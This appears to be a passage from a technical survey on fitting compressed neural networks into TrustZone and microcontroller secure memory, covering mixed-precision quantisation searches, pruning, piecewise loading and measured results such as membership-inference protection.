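This network reached 68.0% accuracy, about 8 points above the best 8-bit version of MobileNetV1 that fitted on the chip, and took about two seconds per image. The full-width MobileNetV1 is slightly larger and more accurate in floating point, but it reached only 64.3% because the rule had to cut many more of its bits.

Rusci and colleagues also found a problem that affects any program with 4-bit weights and integer arithmetic. Developers usually merge batch normalisation into the weights before quantising, which changes the range of each channel. At 4 bits, with one scale per layer, this reduced the full-width network's accuracy to 0.1%. Keeping the normalisation separate, as a few integers per channel, and using a scale for each channel raised accuracy to 66.41%. The extra integers increased the weight memory only from 2.05 to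 2.12 MB.

### HAQ's agent under the same limits

The fixed rule chooses cuts by size alone, regardless of which ones hurt accuracy. Rusci, Fariselli and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Automated Mixed-Low-Precision Quantization for tiny edge microcontrollers*, therefore used HAQ's agent under the same two limits. They allowed only 2, 4 and 8 bits and replaced the shared values with evenly spaced ones so that the network could run in integer arithmetic. If the agent's choice was too big for flash, the software reduced the largest set of weights to the next lower bit width and checked again.

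The search ran for 300 rounds, the first 60 with random bit widths. Each round trained the network once on 20,000 images and tested it on 10,000. When the agent chose bit widths for weights and activations together, the search took 600 rounds.

The agent converged on bit widths that nearly filled the memory, and the best ones it found for the weights came within about 3% of the 2 MB limit. The evenly spaced steps reduced accuracy little, if at all, on the MobileNets. With only the weights quantised, MobileNetV1 reached 70.1%, compared with 69.0% using HAQ's original shared values, and MobileNetV2 reached 70.6%, compared with 71.4%. MNasNet lost more, reaching 67.1% compared with 69.8%.

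With both memory limits in force, the search can be compared with the fixed rule on the same two versions of MobileNetV1:

| Version of MobileNetV1 | Floating point | Fixed rule | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All channels | 70.6% | 64.3% | 68.4% |
| Three quarters of the channels | 68.4% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

The training schedules were different, so the comparison is rough, but it fits HAQ's own results, where the search helps a lot when a network has to shrink a lot. The best version from the search is only 0.4 points better than the best version from the rule, and these are the two that a developer might actually ship.

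Skip connections caused the worst losses. MobileNetV2 fell from 72.0% to 55.1% because the skipped values left so little RAM for its early layers that the agent had to cut the bit widths of their activations severely. With 160 × 160 images, which shrink every grid, the same network reached 67.5%, only 1.3 points below its floating-point accuracy at that size. For activations, shrinking the image can help more than choosing bit widths carefully.

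### Newer methods

Running a training pass for every candidate is slow, and most of the recent work tries to avoid it. One approach is to measure how much damage each width does to each layer, once, and then treat the rest as a packing problem:

minimise Σ dᵢ(bᵢ) subject to Σ nᵢbᵢ ≤ budget

Here nᵢ is the number of weights in layer i, bᵢ is their bit width and dᵢ(bᵢ) is the damage done by that width. Choosing the widths is a version of the knapsack problem in which exactly one item must come from each group and the total weight is limited.

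The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the damage and how they pack. The older HAWQ estimates damage from the curvature of the loss, much like the curvature score for pruning. *Adaptive Distribution-aware Quantization for Mixed-Precision Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even an approximate curvature can be complex to compute. *MixFrag* (2026) measures the sensitivity of each part of a vision transformer (an image network built mostly from large matrix multiplications). It then solves the packing problem exactly by dynamic programming, which builds up the best choice for every possible budget one part at a time. *GAMMA* (2026) keeps the weights frozen and learns a preference for each width in each layer, then uses a packing step to choose widths that meet the budget.

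*MixQuant* (2026) uses the simplest method. It starts every layer of a language model at a low width, such as 3 bits, then repeatedly makes the upgrade with the most benefit for the memory it adds, until no further upgrade fits. This takes almost no time once the upgrades have been scored. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) reports that, on an image-denoising network, its allocation runs 28 to 2,570 times faster than the methods it was tested against.

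All of these add up the damage layer by layer, as if errors in one layer had no effect on the next. Jiang and Lyu (2026), in *MiCoPro*, avoid that assumption by testing whole combinations of bit widths, though far fewer than HAQ does. They train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict a combination's accuracy from a small set already tested. In each round they generate combinations close to the budget, test the one with the highest predicted accuracy and add the result to the training set. They test widths of 4 bits and above without retraining. Below that they train each candidate briefly, because in their experiments accuracy with and without training started to differ considerably there. The method cut running time by up to 40% with an accuracy loss under 3%, on one accelerator design and on processors with extra low-bit instructions. The budget can also be a limit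 on model size.

*Q-PACE* (2026) lets the widths change during training, because the best choice early on may not be the best at the end. It also counts memory more carefully than most papers, including the scale stored with each small block of weights, which brings its 4-bit format to 4.5 bits per weight. *MixQuant* leaves scales out of its totals. On the large Grapeboard convolution, the extra half bit per weight adds 0.28 MiB, which could decide whether the layer fits.

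### The same choice for secure memory

A developer with a fixed amount of secure memory has to choose two things, which are how many of the last layers run inside and how many bits each of them gets. Call the number of layers k. The problem is then

maximise k subject to
Σ (nᵢbᵢ/8 + sᵢ) + P + C ≤ M
accuracy ≥ original accuracy − ε

The sum covers the last k layers, sᵢ is the memory for a layer's scales and biases, and ε is the accuracy loss the developer will accept. The other symbols mean the same as in the fitting condition, and P depends on the width of the activations. On a microcontroller, the first condition again splits into one for flash and one for RAM, and code takes up a substantial part of the flash. For example, the code in Busoye and colleagues' ATmega328P program took 10,578 bytes, alongside 16 KB of weights.

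This is easier than the problems above in two respects. The layers that stay outside take no secure memory, so they can remain in floating point, which leaves the whole accuracy allowance for the few layers inside. There are also few combinations of widths to consider. Three possible widths and four protected layers give 81, so a developer can test them all, starting with the largest k. A search such as HAQ's is worthwhile only when a whole network has to go inside. For the 28 layers of MobileNetV1, three widths give about 23 trillion combinations for the weights alone.

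The choice is harder in another respect. When only the last layers are in secure memory, a developer can save secure memory only by cutting the bits of those layers. Designers usually give the last layer extra bits, and the fixed rule for microcontrollers tends to cut bits from the middle layers.

### Two layers in 5 MiB

At 8 bits, the weights of the Grapeboard's last two layers take about 5.5 MiB, more than the whole secure memory region. With the convolution at 4 bits and the output layer at 8, they take about 3.2 MiB (2.25 + 0.98).

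The opposite choice, with the output layer at 4 bits and the convolution at 8, takes 4.99 MiB, which leaves only 12 KiB of the 5 MiB for everything else.

The region must also hold about 0.29 MiB of working data, assuming 8-bit activations, and the secure world's runtime, which takes 1 or 2 MiB. Scales, biases and the other integers for 2,024 output channels add about 0.02 MiB at 11 bytes per channel. All figures in the table are in MiB.

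| Convolution | Output layer | Weights | Weights and working data | Left for code, 1 MiB runtime | Left for code, 2 MiB runtime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits | 8 bits | 5.48 | 5.78 | none | none |
| 8 bits | 4 bits | 4.99 | 5.30 | none | none |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 3.23 | 3.53 | 0.47 | none |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 2.74 | 3.05 | 0.95 | none |
| 3 bits | 4 bits | 2.18 | 2.48 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
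| 2 bits | 8 bits | 2.10 | 2.41 | 1.59 | 0.59 |

With a 1 MiB runtime, the 4-bit convolution and 8-bit output layer leave 0.47 MiB, which should be enough for a small purpose-built library. The fixed rule would reach this choice in one step. It lowers the convolution's bit width first because that layer holds 82% of the weights, and both layers then fit.

With a 2 MiB runtime, the rule would cut the convolution again, to 2 bits, because it is still the larger layer. A developer who checks accuracy might do better with 3 bits for the convolution and 4 for the output layer, which takes nearly the same memory, though 3-bit weights are slower to unpack. Only tests on the actual network can show which choice is more accurate.

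Suppose the developer also wants to protect the layer before these two, a 3 × 3 convolution from 256 to 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, which is typical of networks that double the channels whenever they halve the grid. Its 1,179,648 weights take 0.56 MiB at 4 bits, but its larger grid doubles the peak memory for activations and scratch data to about 0.57 MiB. With both convolutions at 4 bits and the output layer at 8, the three layers need about 4.4 MiB, too much to fit beside a 1 MiB runtime. With the larger convolution at 2 bits, they need about 3.3 MiB and leave 0.7 MiB for code. So on this board the developer can protect two layers at moderate bit widths, or three if the largest one remains accurate enough at 2 bits.

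### Searches that already involve secure memory

No published work appears to have searched for the best bit widths under a secure memory limit. Several papers come close but search over a different variable.

The closest work on choosing bit widths for a secure memory limit is *IP Protection in TinyML* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which protects whole networks on a Cortex-M33 microcontroller with 256 KiB of RAM. Its system changes how much RAM belongs to the secure world each time the chip switches worlds. For each amount of secure RAM, a grid search over the number of channels and the input size looks for the fastest version of the network that fits and still meets an accuracy target. The network is retrained for each setting. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates, then searches over the RAM amounts. Shrinking the network this way cut inference time by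 30% on average. Bit widths could be added to the grid search, but choosing a separate width for each layer would multiply the number of retraining runs.

Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *TEE-X*, divide a budget of computing time among the layers of vision transformers that run entirely inside OP-TEE on an NVIDIA Jetson board. They set the budget so that the secure world keeps up with the graphics processor outside it. To measure sensitivity, they add random noise to one layer at a time, in proportion to the size of its weights, and record how far accuracy drops. Groups of sensitive layers get a larger share of the budget. They vary the rank of each layer, replacing a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. This also saves memory, but memory is not one of the limits in their formula. The same noise test could also guide the choice of bit widths.

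Other work fixes the width in advance. *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments* (2021) halved the size of fully connected layers in an enclave, a trusted execution environment on Intel processors, and roughly halved the running time in the smaller enclaves. *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks* (Yang, Ramshankar and colleagues, 2024) uses 8 bits throughout so that more of the last layers fit in TrustZone, and searches only over the quantisation scales.

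*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) approaches the problem from the side of security. It asks for the cheapest split of a network whose security risk is within a margin Δ of the risk with the whole network inside:

minimise cost(C) subject to |risk(C) − risk(whole network inside)| < Δ

C is a particular split. This formula has no memory limit and doesn't allow a choice of bit widths, so it can select a split that doesn't fit on a given board. Adding a memory limit would rule out those splits, and letting the bit widths vary would make some of them fit.

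## Compressed networks tested inside TrustZone

Most of the compressed networks described so far ran outside any secure world, so their savings in a trusted application are estimates. A few teams have run compressed networks inside TrustZone and measured accuracy, memory or time on a real board. Several used OP-TEE on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer with a Cortex-A processor. In the largest set of tests, loading weights into secure memory took longer than computing with them, so compression saved the most time when it reduced the number of loads.

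### Pruning a network to fit in fewer loads

Hu and colleagues ran whole image networks on a Raspberry Pi 3 Model B+ with 16 MB of secure memory, 14 MB for the trusted application and 2 MB for the secure world's runtime. They pruned each network on a server, rebuilt its arrays so that the removed parts no longer took up memory, and divided the rest into pieces that the trusted application loaded one after another.

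Their pruning method weakens filters and neurons before removing any. Each one has a mask value, which starts at 1 and multiplies its output. In each round, the software scores every filter and neuron by how strongly the loss depends on its mask, much as SNIP does for single weights, and sorts them by score. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, it then adjusted the masks as follows:

- It multiplied the masks of the top 5% by 1.1.
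- It left the next 25% unchanged.
- It multiplied the masks of the bottom 70% by 0.65.

Once enough masks are below a threshold, here 0.35, the software removes all of the corresponding filters and neurons in one step and retrains the network. A mask that starts at 1 needs three rounds in the bottom group to fall below 0.35 (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.27), so a filter with one or two poor scores can remain. The rest of the network has time to adapt before a filter is removed. Hu and colleagues retrained VGG-16 for 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods with similar pruning rates needed 210,000 to 350,000.

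The suppression could be abrupt for AlexNet and ResNet-50, though. Their factor for the bottom group was 0.3 and their thresholds were 0.35 and 0.5, so one poor round could lower a mask from 1 to below the threshold.

Hu and colleagues worked in Darknet, which is written in C, to avoid the fixed-size arrays of the usual frameworks. They copied the remaining filters into new, smaller arrays in one continuous stretch of memory, and could then release the old arrays.

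The last step divides the network into parts. Each part holds as many consecutive layers as fit in 14 MB along with the first layer's input and the last layer's output. After running a part, the trusted application keeps the output and overwrites the part's weights with those of the next part. Hu and colleagues cut any layer that is too big on its own into groups of filters or neurons, each of which produces a share of the output. VGG-16's first fully connected layer still takes over 70 MB after pruning, so they cut it into six pieces.

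### How much time pruning and packing each save

Hu and colleagues timed each network with and without pruning. They also compared packed parts with the simpler method of loading one layer at a time. The table's first four rows are for ImageNet and the last is for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Original, one layer per load | Original, packed | Pruned, one layer per load | Pruned, packed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
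| VGG-16 | did not run | did not run | 21 loads, 48.73 s | 15 loads, 33.62 s |
| GoogLeNet | 58 loads, 118.34 s | 5 loads, 12.52 s | 58 loads, 117.63 s | 1 load, 4.34 s |
| AlexNet | 23 loads, 64.85 s | 19 loads, 40.32 s | 8 loads, 16.90 s | 3 loads, 8.85 s |
| ResNet-50 | 54 loads, 112.20 s | 11 loads, 25.33 s | 54 loads, 110.40 s | 7 loads, 15.23 s |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 18 loads, 43.35 s | 7 loads, 13.64 s | 15 loads, 39.23 s | 1 load, 4.93 s |

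Pruning removed 62% of GoogLeNet's weights, but it saved less than a second out of 118 when each layer was loaded separately. Packing several layers into each load cut the time to 12.52 s without pruning and 4.34 s with it.

Pruned GoogLeNet takes almost as long as the unpruned version when each layer is loaded separately, because every load has a large fixed delay. Going from 58 loads to 5 saved the unpruned GoogLeNet 105.8 s, or 2.0 s per load, and the same calculation for ResNet-50 also gives 2.0 s. The average GoogLeNet layer takes up only about half a megabyte, so copying data can't account for most of those 2 seconds. Pruning leaves GoogLeNet with the same 58 layers, so it still needs 58 loads.

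AlexNet is different because most of its weights are in two huge fully connected layers, which the program has to load in many pieces. Pruning removed 90% of the weights and cut the number of loads from 23 to 8, even without packing. The table shows each network's speedup over the original with one layer per load.

| Network | Packing only | Pruning only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 9.5 | 1.0 | 27 |
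| AlexNet | 1.6 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 8.8 |

Networks with many small layers gain mostly from packing, and networks with a few very large ones gain more from pruning. Both gains would probably be smaller on a system where each load takes much less than 2 seconds.

The speedups also depend on the baseline, which loads one layer at a time, the slowest reasonable way to run a network that doesn't fit. Even after both steps, the secure world was much slower than the normal world. Pruned GoogLeNet took 1.46 s in the normal world and three times as long in the secure world. Pruned ResNet-50 took eight times as long in the secure world, and pruned VGG-16 about thirteen times. The secure-world times appear to leave out decryption, which Hu and colleagues put at 3–5% of the running time, based on earlier work.

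### Checking the number of loads

If the parts filled secure memory perfectly, the number of loads would be the network's size times the share of weights kept, divided by 14 MB and rounded up. The table compares this estimate with the reported number for packed parts.

| Network | Size | Estimated loads | Reported loads | Weights kept | Estimated loads, pruned | Reported loads, pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
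| VGG-16 | 630 MB | 45 | 43 | 24.9% | 12 | 15 |
| GoogLeNet | 32 MB | 3 | 5 | 37.9% | 1 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 320 MB | 23 | 19 | 9.9% | 3 | 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 150 MB | 11 | 11 | 57.7% | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 95 MB | 7 | 7 | 11.8% | 1 | 1 |

The estimates are close to the number of loads the networks needed. The original AlexNet and VGG-16 needed fewer loads than estimated, probably because the listed sizes include activations, which the program computes in secure memory instead of loading. Their weights alone take 244 MB and 552 MB, which would need 18 and 40 loads. Before pruning, GoogLeNet needed more loads than estimated, perhaps because its parallel branches keep several outputs in memory at once and make it harder to fill each part.

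A developer can therefore predict the effect of pruning fairly well, because it saves a load only if it shrinks the network below the next lower multiple of 14 MB. GoogLeNet takes up 32 MB, so it has to shrink by 56% to fit in a single load, and pruning removed 62% of its weights. Removing 50% would have left 16 MB, which needs two loads.

Some of the paper's numbers conflict. For MobileNetV1 on CIFAR-10, the pruning table gives 89.2% of the weights removed and the timing table gives 60.2%. On ImageNet, they give 55.2% and 52.3%. The pruned MobileNetV1 fits in one load at any of these rates. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the accuracy loss is 0.5 points in one table and 0.24 in the other. For the pruned GoogLeNet, the text gives 0.45 s in the secure world and 0.48 s in the normal world, but the timing table gives 4.34 s and 1.46 s. The table's times are more plausible, because the secure world is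 unlikely to be faster.

In the timing tables, pruning reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points on every network. Hu and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, a MobileNetV1 with half the channels in every layer. On ImageNet, it needed one load, like the pruned version, and took about as long (4.35 s against 4.21 s), but it lost 8.1 points of accuracy, compared with 0.4 for the pruned version.

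They also repeated the GoogLeNet and AlexNet tests with 8 MB and 32 MB of secure memory. More memory cut the loading time of their packed networks by a factor of two to four. It didn't help when GoogLeNet was loaded one layer at a time, because most of the extra memory stayed empty.

*EffTEE* (2025) extends the same design to object detection, in which a network finds and locates several objects in one image. It uses the same steps of gradual suppression, rebuilding arrays and packing parts, under new names. It ran 2 to 60 times faster than earlier ways of protecting networks, compared with the 2 to 30 times that Hu and colleagues reported.

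### Eight-bit weights and convolutions split by channel

Yang and colleagues used the same model of Raspberry Pi, on which a trusted application could allocate at most 16 MB of memory. They protected only the last three layers of each network. Their main difficulty was the peak memory of a single convolution.

Each output channel of a convolution is a sum with one term per input channel, so a program can compute the terms separately without holding the whole input in memory. Yang and colleagues load as many input channels as fit, along with the matching slices of a filter, and repeat until the sum is complete. In the early convolution with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid, the scratch buffer at 8 bits takes 1.72 MiB for the whole input and about 28 KB for a single channel. Loading the input in parts requires extra transfers between the normal and secure worlds.

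They also quantised both weights and activations to 8 bits. The table gives the time per image.

| Network | Size at 32 bits | Size at 8 bits | 32 bits, all outside | 32 bits, three layers inside | 8 bits, all outside | 8 bits, three layers inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 9.76 MB | 2.44 MB | 4.65 s | 13.06 s | 1.88 s | 6.62 s |
| VGG-11 | 36.23 MB | 9.06 MB | 3.97 s | 10.89 s | 1.61 s | 5.53 s |
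| VGG-16 | 57.69 MB | 14.42 MB | 4.65 s | 11.41 s | 1.88 s | 5.80 s |
| ResNet-20 | 1.14 MB | 0.28 MB | 4.19 s | 5.30 s | 1.69 s | 2.27 s |

The 32-bit networks also ran with three layers inside TrustZone, so channel splitting was enough to make the layers fit in these tests. Quantisation roughly halved the running time. With 8 bits, the protected ResNet-20 ran faster than its original unprotected version. The protected AlexNet took 42% longer than its original version and 3.5 times as long as its unprotected 8-bit version.

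The sizes are for the weights of the whole network, most of which stays outside secure memory, so they don't show how much of it the three layers used. The times are also oddly regular. AlexNet and VGG-16 have identical times in the normal world despite differing greatly in size, and quantising to 8 bits speeds up all four networks there by a factor of 2.47 or 2.48. This makes the comparison between networks less reliable than the general finding that 8-bit layers run faster.

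Yang and colleagues then tested membership inference. The attacker computes gradients for the layers outside the secure world. A trained network's gradients tend to be smaller on its training examples than on new ones, so a classifier can learn to tell the two apart. An attack accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Network and data | No protection | DarkneTZ | Last three layers inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
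| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.0% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 94.1% | 70.7% | 59.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 72.4% | 66.9% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 75.5% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 85.0% | 60.6% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-20, Tiny ImageNet | 65.1% | 61.0% | 57.0% |

Hiding three layers protected better than DarkneTZ in every case, by 2.4 to 11.6 points. Hiding more than three did not make the attack any less accurate, so compressing these networks further to fit a fourth or fifth layer would have taken time without improving protection against it.

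### Quantisation scales that blunt membership inference

An attacker who can't see inside a network can still use its scores to guess whether an image was in the training data. Classifiers often give a very high score to the correct class for images they were trained on and spread the scores more evenly for new images. Moving layers into the secure world doesn't help, because the network still has to return the scores.

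Yang and colleagues used quantisation to make the scores less revealing. For every layer except the last, they try 100 scales between 0.1 and 2 and keep the one that changes the output least. For the last layer they choose the scale that minimises

‖O − Ô‖ + α × A

O is the output before quantisation and Ô the output after. A is the accuracy of a trial attack that the developer trains, and α sets the weight given to A. The developer knows which images were in the training data, so the trial attack can be a small ordinary classifier. The network needs no retraining. The full procedure reduced the network's accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

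To test it, they let the attacker train a "shadow model", a similar network used to learn what the scores for training images look like. The table shows the case where the shadow model has the same architecture as the network under attack.

| Network | Attack accuracy before | Attack accuracy after | Accuracy the network lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 87.7% | 69.9% | 0.91 points |
| VGG-11 | 87.9% | 77.2% | 1.33 points |
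| VGG-16 | 87.4% | 84.5% | 0.53 points |
| ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 88.9% | 0.87 points |

The defence works well for AlexNet but barely works for VGG-16. The tests don't include ordinary 8-bit rounding without the extra term for the last layer, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the special choice of scale.

The abstract gives a much larger reduction for ResNet-20, 29.6 points. This is the difference between the attack's accuracy when the attacker knows the architecture (94.4%) and when the attacker uses an AlexNet shadow model against the quantised network (64.8%). The AlexNet shadow model lowered accuracy to 71.7% even without quantisation, so most of the reduction comes from hiding the architecture.

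Yang and colleagues encrypt the file that describes the network, and a trusted application decrypts it when the program starts. But the application then puts the decrypted description in shared memory, which the normal world can read. The attacker they assume, who has full access to the normal world, could probably copy it from there. The smaller reductions in the table are therefore the safer guide.

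### One-bit weights and four-bit transformers

Trusted-DNN, a system from 2021, stored weights in 1 bit and split convolutions into smaller matrices so that a whole network could run in TrustZone. According to Hu and colleagues, it lost a lot of accuracy. That would be consistent with the results Song and colleagues collected, in which AlexNet lost 9.8 points with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations. Hu and colleagues also report that Trusted-DNN ran AlexNet 5.9 times slower than the normal world, compared with 3.7 times slower for their own pruned version, though on different hardware.

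In the most recent test, Wilson and colleagues ran whole vision transformers in OP-TEE on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a much faster board than the Raspberry Pi. They replaced the large weight matrices with products of thinner ones and used quantisation-aware training at 4 bits, keeping 8 bits for the first and last layers. They mainly tested DeiT-Small, which has about 21 million weights, on CIFAR-10 images.

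| Version | File | Peak memory | Accuracy | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, on the graphics processor | 82.66 MB | 154.78 MB | 97.29% | 1.02 s |
| 50% of the arithmetic, in the secure world | 3.48 MB | 21.91 MB | 96.48% | 1.08 s |
| 40% of the arithmetic, in the secure world | 2.93 MB | 18.14 MB | 96.40% | 1.01 s |
| 20% of the arithmetic, in the secure world | 1.75 MB | 10.13 MB | 94.64% | 0.96 s |

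Peak memory is about six times the file size and rises by about 6.8 MB for every extra megabyte in the file, which is close to the factor of 8 between 4-bit and 32-bit numbers. The program computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, so it probably expands most of the weights before using them. Activations can't explain the extra memory, because one layer's activations in a network of this size take only a megabyte or two.

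This is the problem described earlier of storing weights in few bits but computing in many. On a board that gives the trusted application 14 MB, only the smallest version would fit. If the program expanded one layer at a time, all three would probably fit.

At 20% of the arithmetic, dividing it among layers according to their sensitivity gave an accuracy of 94.64%, compared with 91.27% when each layer got the same share.

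The networks lost more accuracy on ImageNet, which is a harder test. A 4.63 MB version of DeiT-Small scored 76.44%, compared with 79.72% for the original. It was still smaller and more accurate than the team's 2-bit version, which took 6.18 MB and scored 71.90%, and its pruned version, which took 33 MB and scored 60.51%.

They also measured how much of the speedup came from compression and how much from faster code, which uses NEON instructions to multiply four numbers at once.

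| Version in the secure world | Accuracy | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network, simple code | 97.29% | 4.43 s |
| Original network, vector instructions | 97.29% | 1.80 s |
| Compressed network, simple code | 96.48% | 1.77 s |
| Compressed network, vector instructions | 96.48% | 1.08 s |

Each change alone made the network about 2.5 times faster, and the vector instructions did so without reducing accuracy or using more memory. A developer whose trusted application uses simple loops should rewrite them with vector instructions before compressing the network for speed. In OP-TEE, using these instructions requires a build option that saves the vector registers whenever the processor switches between the normal and secure worlds.

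The team's main claim, that the secure world matches the graphics processor, is weaker than it looks. Classifying one image with DeiT-Small takes roughly 4 billion multiplications, and the board's graphics processor can do over a trillion a second, so a time of 1.02 s suggests that its program was far from optimal. This doesn't affect the comparison between versions inside the secure world.

### A pruned branch inside and a larger one outside

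Pruning can also shrink the secure part of a network when the rest stays outside. *TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces a network with two parallel branches, one in the normal world and one in the secure world. The normal branch starts as a copy of the original network, and the secure branch has the same structure. After each layer, the normal world sends its activations to the secure world, which adds them to its own. The secure world sends nothing back, so an attacker never sees the secure branch's activations. The secure branch produces the final answer.

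The developer first trains the two branches together, with a penalty that pushes the batch normalisation factors γ towards zero, as in Network Slimming. The pruning then goes through these steps:

1. For each channel, the software adds the factor from the normal-world branch to the factor from the secure branch.
2. It removes the 10% of channels with the smallest sums from both branches.
3. It retrains both branches and repeats the process until accuracy falls by more than the developer allows.
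4. It restores the normal-world branch to its state before the last round of pruning.

The last step gives the two branches different numbers of channels, so that an attacker can't read the structure of the secure branch from the exposed one. This doesn't hide much, because an attacker who knows the method also knows that the branches differ by one round of 10% pruning, and only has to work out which channels are missing.

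Liu and colleagues tested the system on a Raspberry Pi 3 Model B. "Exposed branch" in the table is the accuracy an attacker gets by copying the normal-world branch and using it directly.

| Data and network | Original | Both branches | Exposed branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG18 | 91.29% | 90.72% | 69.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 92.27% | 91.68% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG18 | 67.41% | 68.37% | 42.64% |
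| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | 71.03% | 69.49% | 20.29% |

For VGG18 on CIFAR-10, the secure branch used up to 2.45 times less secure memory than the whole original network would. The time per image fell by a smaller factor. For VGG18 it fell from 2.40 s, with the original running entirely in the secure world, to 1.96 s, and for ResNet20 it fell from 3.74 s to 3.27 s on the same comparison.

The exposed branch is much more useful to an attacker who can retrain it. With all the original training data, the attacker raised the VGG18 branch's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 65.59%, less than 3 points below the protected network. An attacker with that much data could also train a new network from scratch, so this is an upper limit on the risk.

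Liu and colleagues also retrained the pruned secure branch without the normal-world branch. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 87.57% for VGG18 and 89.41% for ResNet20, 3.2 and 2.3 points lower than with both branches. The normal-world branch gives an attacker a starting point for retraining, so a developer who can accept the lower accuracy could run only the pruned branch, which uses no more secure memory and exposes no weights.

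### Whole networks on a microcontroller

In *IP Protection in TinyML* (2023), Wang and colleagues ran seven small networks entirely in the secure world of an STM32L562E-DK, a development board with a Cortex-M33 processor, 512 KiB of flash, 256 KiB of RAM and an SD card. Kiri and colleagues, however, call running a full network in a microcontroller's secure memory "generally infeasible", because even compact models need orders of magnitude more space. The seven networks come from two collections designed for microcontrollers, and the table shows what each needs when it has the whole chip to itself.

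| Task | Network | Flash | RAM | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising spoken keywords | DS-CNN | 144.80 KB | 31.25 KB | 81 ms |
| Recognising spoken keywords | MicroNet | 192.55 KB | 70.14 KB | 233 ms |
| Detecting faults | Deep AutoEncoder | 328.96 KB | 10.57 KB | 8 ms |
| Detecting faults | MicroNet | 327.64 KB | 120.14 KB | 446 ms |
| Detecting whether a person is in view | MobileNetV1, a quarter of the channels | 420.07 KB | 108.82 KB | 257 ms |
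| Detecting whether a person is in view | MicroNet | 363.60 KB | 77.71 KB | 146 ms |
| Classifying images | ResNet-8 | 187.04 KB | 62.32 KB | 373 ms |

Each of the seven networks needs less than half of the chip's RAM. But in the tests, the normal world also blinked a light, kept a log and recorded audio, which takes about 181 KB of RAM in total. These tasks and the largest network together need more RAM than the chip has.

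Wang and colleagues therefore move the RAM boundary between the secure and normal worlds while the chip runs. Before a switch, the secure world encrypts the data it doesn't immediately need, writes it to the SD card and releases the RAM to the normal world. After the next switch, it reads the data back. The card also holds encrypted weights that don't fit in flash. These weights have to pass through RAM, so a network too big for flash also needs more RAM, which is a second reason to compress its weights.

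When a network fitted in the secure world's share of memory, protecting it added only 0.0026% to the running time on average. When a network was too large to fit and each world had a fixed half of the RAM, protection added 15%, mostly for moving and encrypting data. Adjusting the boundary between the two worlds' memory and shrinking the networks cut the extra time by 40% on average, while each network still met the benchmark's accuracy target, such as 90% for spoken keywords and 85% for image classification.

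Besides cutting channels and input size, Wang and colleagues replaced ordinary convolutions with depthwise ones where a layer needed too much RAM. As on the Raspberry Pi, changing how weights were loaded mattered most. The chip can fetch the next layer's weights from the SD card while the processor computes the current layer, if there is RAM to hold them. Without this overlap, running time rose to 1.5 times its best value. Choosing carefully which layers to keep in flash mattered less. Running time rose by 9.4% without it, and it made no difference for the three networks that fit in flash.

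These results weaken the objection that microcontrollers have too little secure memory for a whole network, at least for networks of this size on a chip with 256 KiB of RAM. Wang and colleagues run TensorFlow Lite Micro in the secure world, so the results don't address the other objection from Kiri and colleagues, that a bug in the inference code could expose everything else there.

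## Loading the network in pieces

A developer can also leave the network as it is, keep its encrypted weights in normal memory and load them into secure memory one piece at a time, with each piece overwriting the last. The network keeps its full accuracy, and secure memory needs room for only the largest piece of the weights. However, the program has to move and decrypt every weight again for each input. How much this slows the program depends on how it divides the network and how much arithmetic it does with each byte it decrypts.

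### Cutting by layer, by channel and by row

*Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) described the basic schemes for loading a network in pieces in TrustZone, when OP-TEE gave a trusted application about 7 MB. The simplest scheme loads one layer at a time, so the largest layer determines how much memory the program needs. For two fully connected layers of *n* neurons each, the program must hold *n* activations, *n* constants and *n*² weights.

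If one layer is still too big, the program can compute *s* neurons at a time, which cuts the weights in memory at once from *n*² to *s* × *n*. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs and 4,096 neurons, so its weights take 392 MiB in floating point. One neuron needs only 98 KiB of weights and 98 KiB of inputs. Every neuron reads all the inputs, so the program must either keep them in secure memory or encrypt them, move them out and decrypt them again for every group of neurons.

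In convolutions, the program may need to split the activations instead, for example by channel, as Yang and colleagues did. If it adds each input channel's contribution to running totals for every output channel, it holds little input or scratch data. But it must hold totals for the layer's whole output, so the output's size limits which layers fit.

To split by row, the program loads a few rows of the grid across all channels and computes the matching output rows in full, which it can then encrypt and move out of secure memory. Each output row of a 3 × 3 convolution depends on three input rows and every filter, so splitting by row can't reduce memory use below the size of the layer's weights.

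The table shows what two of VGG-16's convolutions need in floating point, in MiB, with the scratch buffer that Darknet uses.

| Convolution | Whole layer | One input channel at a time | One output row at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
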